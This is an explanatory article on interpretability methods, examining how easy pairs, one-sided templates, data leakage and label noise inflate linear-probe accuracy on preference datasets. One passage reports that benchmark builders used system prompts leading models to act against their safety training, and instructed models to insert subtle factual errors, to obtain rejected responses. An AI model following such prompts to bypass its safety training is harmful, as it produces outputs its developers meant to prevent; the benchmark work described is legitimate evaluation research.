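# Easy Pairs and Repeated Templates in Preference Contrast Datasets

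## Preference pairs, probes and the claim that preference is simple

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks one as chosen (better) and the other as rejected. Developers collect such pairs to train language models to give answers that people like. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, also use them. They run both responses through a model, record the numbers it computes internally, and look for a pattern that distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones. Several groups have reported very simple patterns, sometimes a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. How much these findings reveal about the model depends on which pairs the researchers used.

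For the prompt "How does altitude change the cooking of pasta?", a good answer is "Water boils at a lower temperature up there, so the pasta needs more time." One dataset might pair this answer with "Pasta pasta mountain, the spoon is very tall today and nobody boils the moon." Another might pair it with "Water boils at a lower temperature up there, so the pasta needs less time." A classifier can rank the first pair correctly without any information about cooking, by checking the grammar, looking for a repeated word or looking for any mention of temperature. None of these checks works on the second pair, because the two answers share their grammar, their topic and thirteen of their fourteen words. A classifier that ranks many such pairs correctly must represent, at least partly, the fact that food cooks more slowly in cooler water.

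The margin of a pair is the size of the quality gap between its two responses, and it depends on the judge. Nearly everyone sees a wide margin between the good answer and the nonsense. A physics teacher may see a wide margin in the other pair too, while a hurried annotator sees none, so a margin is hard to interpret without knowing who or what measured it. An easy pair has a wide margin, and nearly any sensible judge, or a crude cue such as grammar, ranks it correctly.

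### From two responses to one score

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Most work on preference uses the residual-stream activation, which La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, describe as the accumulated representation of a token as it passes through the model. Researchers differ in how they represent a whole response as one vector. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, take the activation at the final token, while Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, averages over the last 384 tokens and gets a vector of 2,048 numbers.

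If h(a) is the activation that represents response a, the difference vector of a pair is h(chosen) − h(rejected). Both responses follow the same prompt, so the subtraction removes much of the information about the topic. The mean-difference direction is the average of the difference vectors over a dataset, and researchers often take it as the direction that represents preference. La Cava and Tagarelli compute it from as few as one hundred pairs, without training. A linear probe is a linear classifier that learns a weight vector w while the model stays frozen. It predicts the label from the sign of the weighted sum w · h, or of w · h + b if the probe has a constant term b.

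The standard statistical model of choices between two items is much older than language models. Bradley and Terry proposed it in 1952. Each item has a score r, and

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between scores. A reward model applies this to text. Developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices probable by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method for training the language model itself, keeps that loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) explains that DPO computes r from how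 much more probable a response is under the model being trained than under a reference copy.

Now suppose that the score is linear in the activation, so that r(a) = w · h(a). Then

r(a) − r(b) = w · h(a) − w · h(b) = w · (h(a) − h(b)).

The middle expression scores each response separately and subtracts. It equals the expression on the right, a linear probe on the difference vector with no intercept (added constant), for every pair. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a probe on this identity in *What Do Llamas Really Think?* and wrote it in both forms. An intercept would stay the same when the two responses swapped places, so it would act as a bonus for whichever came first. Sinha and colleagues enter each difference vector twice, once with each sign and with opposite labels, so a fitted intercept would be zero.

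The identity undid an argument in the first version of Kirin's paper. In that version, a probe on difference vectors scored 84.5% and a probe on single replies scored 21.75%, and Kirin concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each. Both figures came from a faulty data split that put one row of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. With pairs kept whole, on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between two assistant replies, the difference probe ranks 61.5% of new pairs correctly and the single-reply probe 60.8%, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kirin has withdrawn the argument and now describes a linear probe as scoring each reply separately and subtracting one score from the other. Detecting preferences that work like rock-paper-scissors, where no hand has a value of its own, would require a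 nonlinear classifier, and Kirin's test for them with small networks was inconclusive.

Easy pairs make it hard to tell what a probe has learned when it gives each response a single score. The score could track any property that responses have to different degrees. A probe that scores fluency has exactly the same form as one that scores correctness, and both pick the same response in the pair with the nonsense reply.

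### How simple researchers take preference to be

The claim is that preference occupies one or a few linear directions in a model with billions of parameters. It comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks encode high-level concepts as directions or subspaces of their activation space. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a family of methods for steering models relies on this hypothesis. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to preference, stating that features related to human preferences, including truthfulness and safety, are often associated with "a few salient linear directions". The paper cites earlier work for this and does not test how many directions there are.

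Their own evidence is a small reward model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. With it they select 256 directions, 128 whose components fire more often on chosen responses and 128 whose components fire more often on rejected ones. A small nonlinear network then turns a response's position along these directions into a score. On a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this method correctly ranked 94.4% of test pairs on SafeRLHF (a safety dataset), 90.2% on a set of adversarial prompts, and 93.6% on pairs from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

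These are good scores for a reward model with so few trainable parameters, but they are weaker evidence that preference depends on a few special directions. Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues selected fewer than 128 directions per side, and 256 is more than "few" usually means. A more serious problem is that accuracy was still 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7% when they replaced the selected directions with random ones. If random directions also carry the label, the label is easy to read, but high accuracy from the selected directions is then little evidence of where preference is stored.

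Other groups make related claims. La Cava and Tagarelli hold that activations encode preference information "in a linearly accessible form", citing as evidence that adding a mean-difference direction to a model's activations during inference raised its scores on mathematics and coding tests. Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that a sparse subset of neurons encodes reward-related information, but by this they mean the correctness of an answer and the model's confidence rather than human preference.

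### Three statements in one

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". For preference, at least three statements tend to run together:

- One can read preference linearly from the activations: some weight vector ranks most new pairs correctly.
- Preference occupies few dimensions: a small subspace holds the information about it.
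- The model uses that direction when it acts: a change along it changes what the model does.

High probe accuracy on new pairs supports the statement about reading, but only for pairs like those in the test set. It does not establish either of the other two statements.

A linear probe returns a single direction on any data, so a successful probe does not show that preference is one-dimensional. For example, ten qualities, such as accuracy, courtesy and clarity, might each make a response better and each have its own axis in activation space. If the chosen response in every pair beats the rejected one by one unit on just one of the ten axes, a probe that weights all ten equally ranks every pair correctly, even though the difference vectors spread over ten dimensions. The probe would also miss an eleventh quality that was absent from the data. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) states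 the strict form of the dimension claim, which is that a linear subspace contains all of the information about a concept. Testing this requires examining what remains outside the subspace, which a single accuracy figure does not measure.

Linearity can also follow simply from the way a language model computes its output. *MetaSteer* (2026) gives the example of two candidate next tokens after the same prompt. The gap between their log-probabilities is exactly linear in the model's final activation, so there is always a direction that favours the preferred token. But that direction depends on the two tokens and may differ from one comparison to the next, so showing that many comparisons share a direction requires separate evidence.

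A model's later layers may not use information that a probe can read. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point and adds that a probe may be reading something other than its intended target. A probe for parts of speech, for instance, can rely on how common a word is. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers erased features that a probe could decode and found that erasing some of them did not change the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's answers.

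Sinha and colleagues found something similar when they trained three small models on preference data by six methods and probed them before and after. DPO made preference harder to read linearly in two of the models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, yet their scores on a conversation benchmark barely changed (from 6.33 to 6.45 and from 7.35 to 7.39 out of ten, with another model as judge). The benchmark is small and the comparison indirect, but this result would be odd if the scores depended mostly on the readable direction.

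To show that a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) have gone furthest with this, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, calculated a utility for each task from the choices, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities. The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87, and at 0.83 when the tasks were on topics left out of the training data. They then added the probe's direction to the activations over one task's words and subtracted it over the other's, each time at 6% of the typical size of an activation. The model chose a task about 99% of the time when the direction was added to it, and about 1% of the time when it was subtracted. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

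This is strong evidence that the direction has a causal role in that model's choices, which the accuracy figures elsewhere do not provide. It does not settle the question for human preference, because the labels were the model's own choices of task, not people's judgements of two responses. It also does not establish how many dimensions preference has, because one direction can have a large effect without being the only one involved. What the probe could decode differed to some degree from what the model used, since steering worked best at layer 23 and the probe generalised best at layer 32.

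### Two faults in the data

Even the modest claim that a probe can read preference depends on the contrast dataset, the set of paired inputs that should differ only in the property under study. If too many of the pairs are easy, a crude cue can separate them without any judgement of preference. The dataset may also have template homogeneity, meaning that it reuses one or a few templates (fixed wordings or formats filled with varying content) throughout. A probe trained on such data may learn a contrast that exists only within those templates.

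Tang and colleagues' word sets combine easy pairs with a repeated template on a small scale. One of the three sets contrasts positive emotions with negative ones, such as happy and sad, and another contrasts moral actions with immoral ones, such as helping and stealing. The study presents the words to the model in a fixed question. This design suited a study of social bias, which needed a clear contrast to start from, but it would be weak evidence for a claim about how a model represents the quality of a full answer.

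Researchers often control for response length, since annotators may favour longer replies. On Kirin's pairs, the rule "pick the longer reply" is right only 51.8% of the time, so length is already a weak cue there. Matching lengths also fixes neither the easy pairs nor the repeated templates. All three pasta answers have fourteen words, and changing the length of the text inside a template doesn't change the template.

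## How pair construction sets the quality gap, and what probes then score

Dataset builders set most of the quality gaps in a preference dataset before anyone labels a pair, when they choose where the two responses come from. Some take two genuine attempts at an answer and ask a person to choose. Others pick from a ranked list or ask a model for a deliberately bad answer. All of these methods produce rows with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, but the pairs differ in the size of the quality gap and in what else distinguishes the two responses.

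### Pairs of natural responses

For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers talked to an AI assistant and chose between two candidate replies, so the two members of a pair share the whole conversation up to the last reply. Similar models wrote both replies, and nothing in the procedure makes one of them bad. The typical quality gap should therefore be narrow, though the dataset records only which reply the worker chose, not how much better they thought it was.

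Narrow gaps also make labels unreliable. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives this from a simple model of annotation. Each response has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and chooses the response with the higher total, so an annotator chooses the worse response when their bias favors it by more than the gap in true score. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, the choices of randomly selected annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula. At a gap of 0.5, the better response gets only 62% of the choices, so under this model even careful annotators disagree about close pairs.

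UltraFeedback collects four responses to each prompt from a pool of weaker and stronger language models and has GPT-4 score them. A common way to turn these scores into pairs is to match the top-scoring response with one of the other three. The margin is then the difference between their GPT-4 scores, which may be small or large.

Nectar has seven responses to each prompt, ranked by GPT-4, which gives 21 possible pairs per prompt. Two datasets can both be called Nectar and still be very different if one pairs the first-ranked response with the seventh and the other pairs the third with the fourth.

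A short calculation shows how much the pairing matters. Suppose that the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution and that the judge ranks them without error. The average gap between the chosen and the rejected response, in standard deviations of quality, is then:

| How the builder forms the pair | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring ranks in a list of seven | 0.45 |
| Two random responses, the better one chosen | 1.13 |
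| Best of four against a random other | 1.37 |
| Best of seven against a random other | 1.58 |
| Best of four against the worst | 2.06 |
| Best of seven against the worst | 2.70 |

The prompts and the models are the same in every row. If one standard deviation equals one unit on the Bradley–Terry scale, people would choose the better response about 61% of the time at a gap of 0.45 and about 94% of the time at 2.70. Real lists often have a wider spread because they mix strong and weak models. Judging errors narrow the gap, since some of the responses that a judge ranks last are not the worst.

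Some builders label by source instead of using a judge, always marking the strong model's response as chosen and the weak model's as rejected. The average quality gap in the pairs is then the gap between the two models, and a pair is mislabeled whenever the weak model answers better. A more serious problem is that authorship predicts the label perfectly. If the strong model often uses numbered lists and the weak one often opens with "Sure!", a probe can separate the responses by these features without detecting quality.

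Reward models respond somewhat to authorship. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models rank the responses of eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from the language model they were built on, or from its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. This preference was slight, and a reward model can favour familiar text without identifying its author. Still, it is a reason to distrust any contrast dataset in which each side has a different author. One subset of the benchmark tests whether responses obey a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter u. For this subset, Malik and colleagues took all the responses to a prompt from the same model to keep general quality roughly constant.

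### Bad responses made on purpose

Good models produce few bad answers to some prompts. Malik and colleagues had this problem with harmful requests, which the great majority of recent models handled properly. To get enough rejected responses, they had to add system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that led models to act against their safety training.

Another way to get a bad response is to damage a good one, as in the pasta answer that ends in "less time". A planted error leaves the author, the topic and nearly all the wording unchanged, which removes most crude cues. The size of the quality gap depends on the error, since a wrong dose in a medical answer matters more than a misspelt street name. But edits can leave traces. Suppose an editor changes a composer's birth year from 1860 to 1880 and leaves a later sentence in which she turns 40 in 1900. A check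 for contradictions would find the damaged version without any knowledge of the composer.

Asking a model to answer badly is quicker than editing. RewardBench 2 does this in two ways. For part of its factuality subset, it used a system prompt instructing the model to make subtle factual errors. For its "Focus" subset, which tests whether reward models score on-topic answers higher, a language model slightly rewrote each prompt, and the answers to the rewritten prompts served as rejected responses to the originals. These answers can be fluent and correct but still poor responses, because they answer a different question. In both cases, the builder can request a quality gap of a certain size but can't guarantee it, because the model may make a more obvious error than intended or none at all.

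### Natural errors were harder to detect than requested ones

The factuality subset allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of error. Each item has one accurate response and three inaccurate ones, and a reward model passes if it scores the accurate one highest, so guessing passes 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the responses into accurate and inaccurate. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate of the four and discarded the items on which the two judges disagreed, about 30% of the total.

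Malik and colleagues built three versions of the subset, in which the rejected responses contained only natural errors, only errors made on instruction, or a mixture. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models, and they conclude that reward models are good at detecting instructed errors. They still published a mixture, with 213 natural and 269 instructed completions, because natural errors alone would have yielded too few items. They report only the order of difficulty, not the scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

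Requested errors could be easier to detect for several reasons. A model asked for an error may make a larger one than it would by accident. It may also write differently, for instance by stating the false claim with unusual emphasis. The prompts may differ too, since natural errors occur mostly on questions that are hard for models, whereas a model can insert an error into an answer to an easy question. Finally, the labels for natural errors may be less accurate. If GPT-4o and Claude share a misconception, a reward model that prefers the correct response would be marked wrong, and part of the extra difficulty of natural errors would not be real.

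The reward models do not seem to have found the bad responses by recognising who wrote them. If they had, the task should have become harder when all four responses came from the same model. Malik and colleagues found no clear difference in difficulty, and the reward models' scores under the two arrangements correlated at more than 0.85.

The result is a warning for interpretability researchers who build contrast datasets by instruction. A researcher might ask a model for a good answer and then a bad one, and train a probe to tell the two apart. The label records which instruction the model received. This usually matches quality, but a direction that separates the two groups could represent "this text was meant to be wrong" as easily as "this text is worse". An accidental mistake makes a text worse without being intended. The problem is worse if the researcher leaves the instruction in the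 input while recording activations, because the probe can then rely on the instruction alone. The ablation shows that reward models' success on requested errors overstates their success on natural ones, even though reward models are language models with more training for the task than a probe gets. It did not test probes, so it does not show that any particular probe has this fault.

Results on the same benchmark suggest that detecting different kinds of bad responses takes different skills. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork. When they started from the Tulu 8B model, training on the Tulu pairs gave 74.3% on factuality and 71.3% on Focus, while training on the Skywork pairs gave 62.9% and 93.7%. For all five of the smaller starting models, the Skywork pairs gave lower factuality scores and higher Focus scores than the Tulu pairs.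 A reward model can therefore become very good at rejecting off-topic answers while getting worse at rejecting false ones. If a contrast dataset contains only one kind of bad response, a high score on it is weak evidence of the ability to detect other kinds.

### Probe accuracy on three datasets

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, ran the same probes on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Many communities cannot afford to label tens of thousands of pairs, so the researchers planned to label about 500, train a linear probe on them, use the probe to label the rest, and then train a language model on the result. This works only if the activations carry preference information.

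They took models from three families, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, both before and after preference training. The probe learns to label single responses as chosen or rejected, and it ranks a pair by comparing its outputs for the two responses. It made no difference whether the probe used the average activation over the response, the last token's activation or the strongest activation. Including the prompt in the average made chosen and rejected responses indistinguishable. Accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that the probes ranked correctly, first for the pretrained model and then for the preference-trained one.

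| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2, 57.7 | 62.6, 62.8 | 77.7, 79.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5, 61.0 | 60.2, 62.3 | 79.0, 80.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7, 59.4 | 62.1, 60.0 | 75.3, 76.3 |

The dataset affects scores much more than anything about the model does. The lowest score on Nectar is 12.5 points above the highest on either of the other datasets. Preference training changes scores by at most 2.1 points, which is within the margin of error for most of the measurements (±1.5 to ±4 points). Even the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model scores far higher on Nectar than the larger models do on HH-RLHF. Someone who saw only the Nectar scores would conclude that these models represent preference much more clearly than the HH-RLHF scores suggest.

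Nectar is also the easiest of the three datasets for other methods. Galatolo and Beloucif prompted Qwen 3 14B to judge the pairs, and it matched 89.9% of the labels on Nectar, 71.2% on UltraFeedback and 47.2% on HH-RLHF. A small classifier that they fine-tuned on 500 labels scored 85.5%, 57.2% and 56.5%, respectively. However, the smallest Qwen model did no better than chance on Nectar when prompted (49.8%), while a probe on its activations reached 75.3%.

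Wide margins are an obvious possible reason Nectar is easy, since a ranked list of seven responses makes them easy to get. But the paper does not specify which ranks the probes compared. The margin could explain a great deal if the pairs matched first place against last, but if they matched adjacent ranks, something else must make Nectar easy. Length may also contribute, since the probe's errors on Nectar involved responses of unequal length. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest training on length-controlled pairs where lengths are unbalanced.

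They did rule out one artifact, memorisation of Nectar's labels. Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and Nectar in November 2023, yet a probe on Llama 2 still reached 78.3%. When they shuffled the chosen and rejected labels, the two groups of activations collapsed onto the same centre. They take this as confirmation that the separation comes from preference, but it is weaker evidence. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and every property of the text, so it would have the same effect if the separation came from writing style, response length or who wrote the response.

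Some of their statistics also make the groups seem further apart than they are. They report Cohen's d, the distance between two group averages in units of the spread within a group, at 2.63 to 3.75 over the full activation space, and they call anything above 0.8 large. On a single axis, a distance of 2.63 would let a simple cut-off classify about 91% of responses correctly. The probes are far less accurate than that, and the two groups mostly overlap in the plots. Across thousands of dimensions, tiny differences, including accidental ones, can add up to a large total distance. A kernel test, which compares the whole shape of two distributions, distinguishes the datasets better. It found a difference between chosen and rejected activations six to nine times as large on Nectar as on HH-RLHF.

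### HH-RLHF with more data and a stronger reader

Kirin's results suggest that having only 500 labels is not the main limit on probe accuracy on HH-RLHF. Kirin's linear probe had 32,000 training pairs, 64 times as many as in Galatolo and Beloucif's default set-up, and scored 61.5%, the same accuracy that they found with Llama. It used the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that passes each token through its layers four times. The results agree closely even though the two studies used different models and methods, but Kirin is a single author working with one model family.

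A small neural network that scores each reply separately did somewhat better, at 64.9%. About one point of its 3.3-point lead came from a change in the input, which Kirin had compressed to 512 dimensions, and the other 2.3 came from the network's nonlinear scoring. So on these pairs, where a classifier using only length and the overall size of the activations gets 52.9%, a linear probe can't capture some of the information about preference in the activations.

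Besides the faulty split behind its 84.5%, the paper's first version made a mistake with the order of the replies, which produced its other headline figure, 95.2%. Kirin had trained a network that reads two replies together and tested it with the preferred reply always first. A rerun of that test gave 94.9%. With the preferred reply second, the same network scored 19.2%, because in about three quarters of pairs it chose whichever reply came first. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy is 64.7%. Each mistake added more than 20 points, which exceeds the average difference between HH-RLHF and Nectar in the study by Galatolo and Beloucif, so an evaluation error can make a hard dataset look easier than an easy one.

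### Two very different scores on UltraFeedback

Sinha and colleagues also probed UltraFeedback, but their figures are inconsistent with the other results. Before their own preference training, linear probes scored 76.6% on SmolLM3, 84.4% on Llama 3.2 and 89.0% on Qwen3. Galatolo and Beloucif found 60.2% and 62.3% for Llama 3.2 at the same size.

Differences between the studies could explain some of this. Sinha and colleagues trained directly on difference vectors and used 10,000 pairs, while the other study used 500 by default. The two studies may also have converted GPT-4's scores into pairs differently. Excluding pairs with close scores would widen the margins and raise accuracy.

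The test data may also have leaked into the training data. Sinha and colleagues turn each pair into two mirrored rows and use five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the rows and tests it on the remaining fifth, five times. They do not mention keeping the two rows of a pair in the same fold. If they assigned rows to folds at random, about 80% of the test rows would have their mirror image in the training set, and a probe that has fitted one of the two rows automatically gets the other right. Kirin found this fault in the first version's linear probe. To turn a true accuracy of 62% into the reported 84.4%, the probe would need to be right on 90% of the leaked rows, since 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 62 = 84.4. A probe with thousands of weights might well achieve that on pairs it has seen. This does not show that a leak occurred, and keeping pairs together would have prevented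 one. Until someone repeats the test with pairs kept together, the figures are weak evidence that UltraFeedback is easy.

Probe accuracy rose to between 92.2% and 97.0% after training with KTO, a preference-training method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. Sinha and colleagues attribute the rise to changes that KTO makes inside the model. However, they drew the probe's pairs from the version of UltraFeedback that went with each training method, and the KTO version lists separate responses rather than pairs. The test pairs may therefore have changed along with the model. The choice of version cannot explain all the differences between methods, because PPO and GRPO shared one and still gave very different scores on Llama (84.7% and 94.6%). But all the trained models had also learned from UltraFeedback, so their activations may reflect labels from that training.

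### Could noisy labels explain the low scores?

Galatolo and Beloucif have another explanation for the low scores on HH-RLHF. They cite agreement between annotators of about 63% and conclude that a probe scoring 60% is close to the ceiling set by human consistency. If they are right, the HH-RLHF scores are weak evidence about margins, because the models might represent preference well even though the labels are too inconsistent for a probe to score much higher.

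A probe can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Suppose two annotators each independently pick the better response with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.63 gives p ≈ 0.755, so a perfect judge of quality would match about 75.5% of the labels.

That calculation treats all pairs as equally hard. At the other extreme, annotators all agree on 26% of the pairs and label the rest at random. Agreement is again 63%, since 0.26 + 0.74/2 = 0.63, but a perfect judge would also match only 63% of the labels. The true ceiling should therefore lie between 63% and 75.5%. The range stays the same if the 63% is agreement between an ordinary annotator and a more reliable checker. Kirin's nonlinear network, at 64.9% with a confidence interval from 63.8% to 65.9%, is already above the bottom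 of that range.

Averaged over the six models in the table, the probes score 59% on HH-RLHF and 78% on Nectar. If label errors are independent of the probe's own errors, the probe's accuracy against the correct labels is (a − e) / (1 − 2e), where a is the measured accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. If 24.5% of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong, 59% becomes about 68%, and roughly half of the difference from Nectar remains. If 37% are wrong, it becomes about 86%, and no gap remains. Both results assume that Nectar's labels contain no errors. Label noise could therefore explain anywhere from half of the difference to all of it, and the agreement figure is not enough to narrow that range.

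The assumption that the two kinds of error are unrelated is also doubtful. In the model of Sun and colleagues, annotators err most often on pairs with a narrow gap, and a probe should find those pairs hard too. Noise is then partly a result of narrow gaps, and is a separate explanation only to the extent that annotators were careless, or had different ideas of a good reply, on pairs with a wide gap.

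Results on UltraFeedback suggest that label noise doesn't fully explain low probe accuracy. The dataset's labels come from GPT-4, and Qwen 3 14B matched 71.2% of them without any training on them, so they are consistent enough to allow a score well above 63%. Yet probes reached only 60–63%, about the same as on HH-RLHF. The comparison is loose because Qwen 3 14B is much larger than the probed models.

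The judge probably failed on HH-RLHF because it and the crowdworkers used different criteria for a good reply. The dataset combines helpfulness with harmlessness, and a reply can gain on one by losing on the other. Noise alone does not seem to explain the failure. Qwen 3 14B scored 47.2%, slightly below chance, while probes on much smaller models reached about 60%, and pure noise would have kept the probes near chance too.

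HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Nectar differ in content, in who judged the responses, in how noisy the labels are and in how wide the margins can be. Wide margins could explain the higher scores on Nectar, but so could cleaner labels, a more uniform standard of quality or recognisable authors. Isolating the effect of the margin requires pairs that differ in little else, for example by comparing pairs of neighbouring ranks with pairs of distant ranks from the same list, with the same prompts and judge.

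## How repeated templates create a direction of their own

The answers in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Nectar are free-form, so their wording varies from pair to pair. Researchers who want a cleaner contrast often write their own pairs by filling one or two fixed templates with hundreds of items. The effect of a repeated template depends on whether it is the same on both sides of the pair.

Sometimes the repeated template differs between the two sides of each pair. The model might read each prompt once after the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and once after "You are a harmful assistant", or read each question once with "Yes" appended and once with "No". The difference in wording then enters every difference vector, whatever the rest of the text is about.

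In other datasets, both sides of a pair share one template, as in the word sets of Tang and colleagues, where the same question surrounds "happy" and "sad". Subtraction then cancels most of the template, but the direction is still learned in a single context and may not work in another. If the researcher splits pairs randomly into training and test sets, the same template appears in both, so a high test score doesn't show that the direction works with other templates. Holding out whole templates for the test set can reveal whether it does.

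### When the wording differs between the two sides

A small calculation shows how much damage a one-sided template can do. Suppose every difference vector is the sum of a preference signal of length 1, which is the same in every pair, and a template offset of length 3, at right angles to the signal. The offset is the change in activation that comes from reading "helpful" instead of "harmful".

With one template, the mean-difference direction is the signal plus the whole offset. Its cosine with the signal (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is 1/√(1 + 9) = 0.32, so the direction that the researcher calls "preference" mostly reflects the template's wording. More pairs from the same template do not help, because each has the same offset.

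Writing more templates helps. Suppose the researcher uses K templates equally often, and their offsets are at right angles to each other and to the signal. Averaging leaves the signal's length unchanged but shrinks the offsets to a combined length of 3/√K. The cosine becomes 1/√(1 + 9/K), which is 0.71 for 9 templates and 0.89 for 36.

The assumption that the offsets are unrelated is the most likely to fail. A researcher who needs 36 versions of the instruction will write pairs such as "helpful" against "harmful", "kind" against "cruel" and "honest" against "deceitful", all of which contrast an instruction to behave well with an instruction to behave badly. Averaging does not remove what the offsets have in common. The last column of the table gives the cosine when any two offsets have a cosine of 0.25 with each other.

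| Number of templates | Cosine with the signal, unrelated offsets | Cosine with the signal, related offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Using templates unevenly does similar harm. If one of 36 unrelated templates supplies half of the pairs, the cosine drops from 0.89 to 0.55. The calculation leaves out noise and assumes the signal is identical in every pair, both of which favor the method.

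A low cosine need not lower the test score. In the one-template dataset, the direction ranks every pair correctly. If someone swapped the responses, so that the worse one followed the "helpful" instruction, the signal would contribute −1 and the offset +9, and the direction would still pick the side with the "helpful" instruction. With nine unrelated templates the two would cancel, and the direction would follow the quality of the response only with more than nine. In this example, a linear probe trained by logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights learns the same direction and makes the same mistakes.

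### Removing the offset in contrast-consistent search

The oldest evidence comes from research on truth, done on models that are now long out of date. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out, without using any labels, whether a model represents the right answer to a yes–no question. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they ran the model once with "Yes" appended and once with "No". The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. The first difference is a template offset.

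To remove the template's direction, Burns and colleagues averaged the activations of all the "Yes" texts separately for each prompt wording and subtracted that average from each activation. They did the same for the "No" texts. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), then trains a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true. Training pushes the probabilities for the two texts in a pair to add up to one, and pushes one of them close to zero.

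The subtraction is harmless because the researchers balanced the answers so that "Yes" was right about half the time. In the worked example's terms, half of the difference vectors are the offset plus the signal, and half are the offset minus the signal. Their average is the offset alone, so subtracting it leaves the signal.

The correction that made CCS possible requires data in which the template and the label vary independently, so it does not work on a preference dataset with "helpful" on every chosen side. Every difference vector in that dataset is the template's offset plus the preference signal. The average therefore contains both, and subtracting it removes the preference signal along with the effect of the wording.

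Once the pairs are in this form, CCS and a simpler method perform about equally well. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The simpler method ignores the rule about probabilities and takes the direction along which the corrected difference vectors vary most, called the top principal component. It answered 70.1% correctly (later commentary on the paper quotes 69.2%). Either figure is close enough to suggest that the accuracy comes mostly from the pairs. A supervised probe reached 83.7%, so neither method recovered all the information in the activations.

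This near-tie does not hold for every model or every token. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model, T0, out of the average because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. On T0, the principal component scored 65.3% and CCS scored 77.6%. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the result also depends on which token the researcher reads. On Llama 2 7B, the two methods were level at the answer word. At the full stop after it, CCS still scored 92–98% on three datasets, while the principal component fell to 51–56%.

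Schouten and Bloem point out that the contrasted feature is often one of the top principal components, especially at the answer token, because of how people create contrastive data. In preference datasets too, if the builder puts the contrast at a certain word and then reads the activation there, a prominent direction partly results from that choice.

### Shared words that do not cancel

Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had demonstrated this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added a meaningless word at the end, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.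 On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, methods that had classified the reviews well now got 50% right. Principal components and a clustering method sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did CCS in a substantial number of runs, some with 100% accuracy.

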